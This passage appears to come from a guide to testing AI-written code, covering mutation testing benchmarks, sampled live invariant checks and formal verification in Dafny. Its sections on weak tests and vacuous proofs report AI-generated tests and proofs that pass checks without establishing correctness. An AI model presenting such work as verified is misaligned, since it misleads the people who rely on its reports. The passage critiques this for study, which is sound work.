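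Each mutant needs another run of the suite, so testing 30 refresh lines with a two-minute suite takes an hour. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) predicts that this step will be the bottleneck in thorough testing, since mutants that share one copy of the code interfere with each other. Some mutants are also harmless. If a later line repeats the refresh, deleting the first one changes nothing, so no test can detect the deletion.

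A larger limitation is that we can only delete existing lines, and `import_list` has no line that updates the total value. Mutation testing can show that no test checks the total after `add`, but a new test for `add` won't run `import_list`. The random sequences above would expose the missing update if importing is one of the operations.

Agents' tests do poorly by this measure. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) gave agents detailed specifications of 165 command-line programs and asked for a full test suite for each. It then ran each suite on mutants of the program, an average of 74 per program, each of which broke one requirement.

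| Model | Tests that pass on the correct program | Mutants killed | Cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 56% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 50% | $2.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 38% | $0.89 |

The same models wrote programs from these specifications that passed 87 to 93 percent of the reference tests, so they apparently interpreted the requirements correctly. One mutant produced a script for the wrong command shell. A test written by Opus requested that script but checked only that it was long and mentioned some commands, so the mutant survived. Pooling the suites of Opus, Sol and a Gemini model raised the share of killed mutants by only about five percentage points over Opus alone.

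Tests written by people also miss faults. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), human-written test suites killed 57 percent of the mutants, while Claude's killed 75 percent and Codex's killed 55 percent.

The surviving mutants can guide the next round of testing. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) showed a model the mutants that its first suite had missed and asked it for tests to kill them, repeating this for up to four rounds. On four Python modules, the new tests killed an average of 78 percent of the survivors. The sample is small, and the 95 percent interval runs from 59 to 94 percent.

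Otterson's first comparison of two models also failed silently. It showed a huge difference between them, but a limit on output length had cut off the wordier model's tests.

Standard tools make mutants by simple rules, such as swapping < for >. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) reports that Meta instead has a model write realistic faults for a particular concern and then write tests that catch them. A team worried about stale data could ask for faults in which one write path omits a refresh.

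### Checking invariants on live data

A program can also check its own invariants while real users are running it, and it can keep the cost down by checking only a random sample of operations:

```python
def after_change(inv):
    if random.random() < 0.001:
        units = sum(inv.stock.values())
        if inv.total != units:
            log.error("total %s, counted %s", inv.total, units)
            alert()
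```

If the check runs on a random one in 1,000 operations and counting the stock takes 20 milliseconds, it adds an average of 20 microseconds per operation. The inventory's total usually stays wrong after the first faulty removal, so the check finds the error after about 1,000 more operations. If the total becomes correct again after 50 operations, the check has only a 4.9 percent chance of catching the error. Over 100 such errors, the chance of catching at least one is 99.3 percent.

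The sampling should be random, so that the checks don't always run just after a refresh. The function should not correct the total, because quietly replacing a wrong value would be a silent fallback that hides the missing line. In a program that handles several orders at once, the function also needs to block changes while it counts, or a sale during the count can set off a false alarm.

Live checks catch only problems that someone thought to check for. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied a personal assistant built on language models, with 4,286 unit tests and 827 automatic checks of its rules and settings. People looking at the output caught roughly 70 percent of its silent failures, and the tests and checks kept passing during most incidents. Some errors were especially hard to spot because a language model had turned them into fluent text for the user. The study covers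 a single system, and other teams may have better checks.

Writing invariants by hand takes time. *FlyCatcher* (2026) describes a system that derives live checks from a project's existing tests, on the grounds that invariants inferred statistically from past runs are often wrong. A model can also write assertions, but according to *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026), many of them either fail on correct runs or are too weak to reject a faulty version. It's therefore worth breaking the program on purpose, as Wu does, to see whether a new check catches the fault.

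### Proofs of generated programs

All these methods test a limited number of cases. *Formal verification* proves that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, and software checks each step of the proof. For the inventory, the specification would require `total` to equal the sum of the stock after every operation. The checker would then reject `remove` without running it.

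AI agents can now produce many such proofs. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) verified 725 of the 782 programs in a benchmark for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task, requiring agents to write both the code and the proofs for 43 projects with several modules each. The best agent fully solved 27 projects. Ten projects were not solved by any agent, and the remaining difficulties largely involved rules that span several modules. Stale data often breaks this kind of rule, because one module changes the data while another keeps an old copy.

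Proofs still take many attempts and a lot of human work. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) tested their own system of seven cooperating agents on 687 programming-contest problems in Rust. It succeeded from start to finish in 535 of 6,870 attempts, or about one in 13. People also have to check the specifications. Ye and colleagues reviewed all of theirs by hand, and formal proofs later exposed several errors they had missed. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that verified software is used in cryptography, operating-system kernels and compilers, but remains rare in production.

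A proof also can't make up for a weak specification. This Dafny program, based on an example from Vempaty and colleagues, is supposed to return the largest number in a list:

```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) {
  result >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

Dafny has to prove that the program satisfies the `ensures` line. That line requires only that the result not be negative, so Dafny accepts a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. A proper specification would require the result to be in the list and no number in the list to be larger than the result.

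Vempaty and colleagues also reproduced another group's method for generating verified code and ran it on HumanEval. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs, but 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no `ensures` line, so Dafny had no stated result to prove. The method's prompt had put the expected results into checks that Dafny assumes to be true and tests only when the program runs. Only 1.9 percent of the accepted programs had an `ensures` line that referred to a separately defined specification. This figure is less informative because it leaves out conditions written directly into the program, which can also be meaningful.

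Requiring a link to a specification doesn't catch every failure. The seven-agent system enforces this requirement, but 11 percent of its verified programs on one Rust benchmark and 15 percent on another failed hidden tests. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) also found programs that passed verification even though tests showed their specifications were weak or wrong.

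A sensible specification can still omit an important requirement. For example, one specification in the *Vero* benchmark requires a newly created bank account to have a balance of zero. On its own, it would allow a program that erases every other account whenever it creates a new one. *Vero* avoids this by giving each function several specifications that constrain one another. Specifications that cover only a program's results also allow memory leaks.

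An existing program can sometimes serve as the specification. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents write a faster version of a program and prove that it always gives the same results as the original. This works well for code that uses a cache or index, because a slower version without one is usually easy to write. But the faster version inherits any mistakes in the original.
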